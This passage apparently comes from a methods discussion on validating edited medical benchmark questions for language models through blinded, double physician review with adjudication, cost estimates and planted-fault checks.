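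The physician answers before seeing the key because of what happened to agreement in the MedQA relabelling. The third stage is separate because a question's plausibility doesn't determine whether its key is valid. Clinician B's rejections in the study by Xu and colleagues would be easier to interpret if B had said whether each rejected question was implausible, had a faulty key, or both.

Physicians shouldn't know whether a model changed its answer, since that might bias them for or against the edit. They also shouldn't know which questions were edited, so the tester can mix in the unedited versions and give the two versions of each question to different physicians. If the physicians reject 8% of the edited questions and 7% of the originals, the edits have probably done little damage. Physicians who saw only the edited questions would report an 8% fault rate, with no baseline to compare it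 to.

Two physicians should rate each version independently, after practising on shared examples to agree on a standard. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of step-by-step medical reasoning, shows that double review is possible at scale. Its team recruited 86 physicians to validate 14,982 items, and in 98.6% of the review records a second physician checked the first one's work. A second physician who sees the first verdict can correct mistakes but may also defer to it. To measure agreement, the team had another physician annotate 1,000 of the items independently.

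When either physician objects, a third should compare the two versions of the question, read both physicians' reasons, and decide whether the edit introduced the fault or the original already had it. A majority vote would work less well, because it would overrule a physician who was the only one to notice a real fault. If the third physician can't decide, the tester should leave the question out of the score and report how many were excluded for this reason.

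This would be feasible for a test as small as the hypothetical one with 378 questions and 26 flips. The tester could select all 26 flips and a random sample of 150 edited questions, about ten of which would already be among the flips, and add the unedited versions of the 150. That makes about 316 texts. The physicians who relabelled MedQA took an average of 255 seconds per question, so two ratings of each text would take about 45 hours in total, plus the adjudicator's time.

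If the adjudicator found that the edits introduced no faults in the random sample, the chance that the 378 questions contained six or more such faults would be below 5%. Key shifts would then be unlikely to explain a loss of seven questions, as long as the physicians had noticed nearly every fault. The tester can check this by planting a few edits known to change the answer, such as replacing "arrhythmia" with "heart conduction disorder", and counting how many the physicians catch.

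A question that fails the review can still be useful. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* proposes keeping impossible questions and changing the answer key to "not applicable", so that a model gets credit for declining to answer. The question about a glucose of 25 with no unit could stay in a test in the same way.
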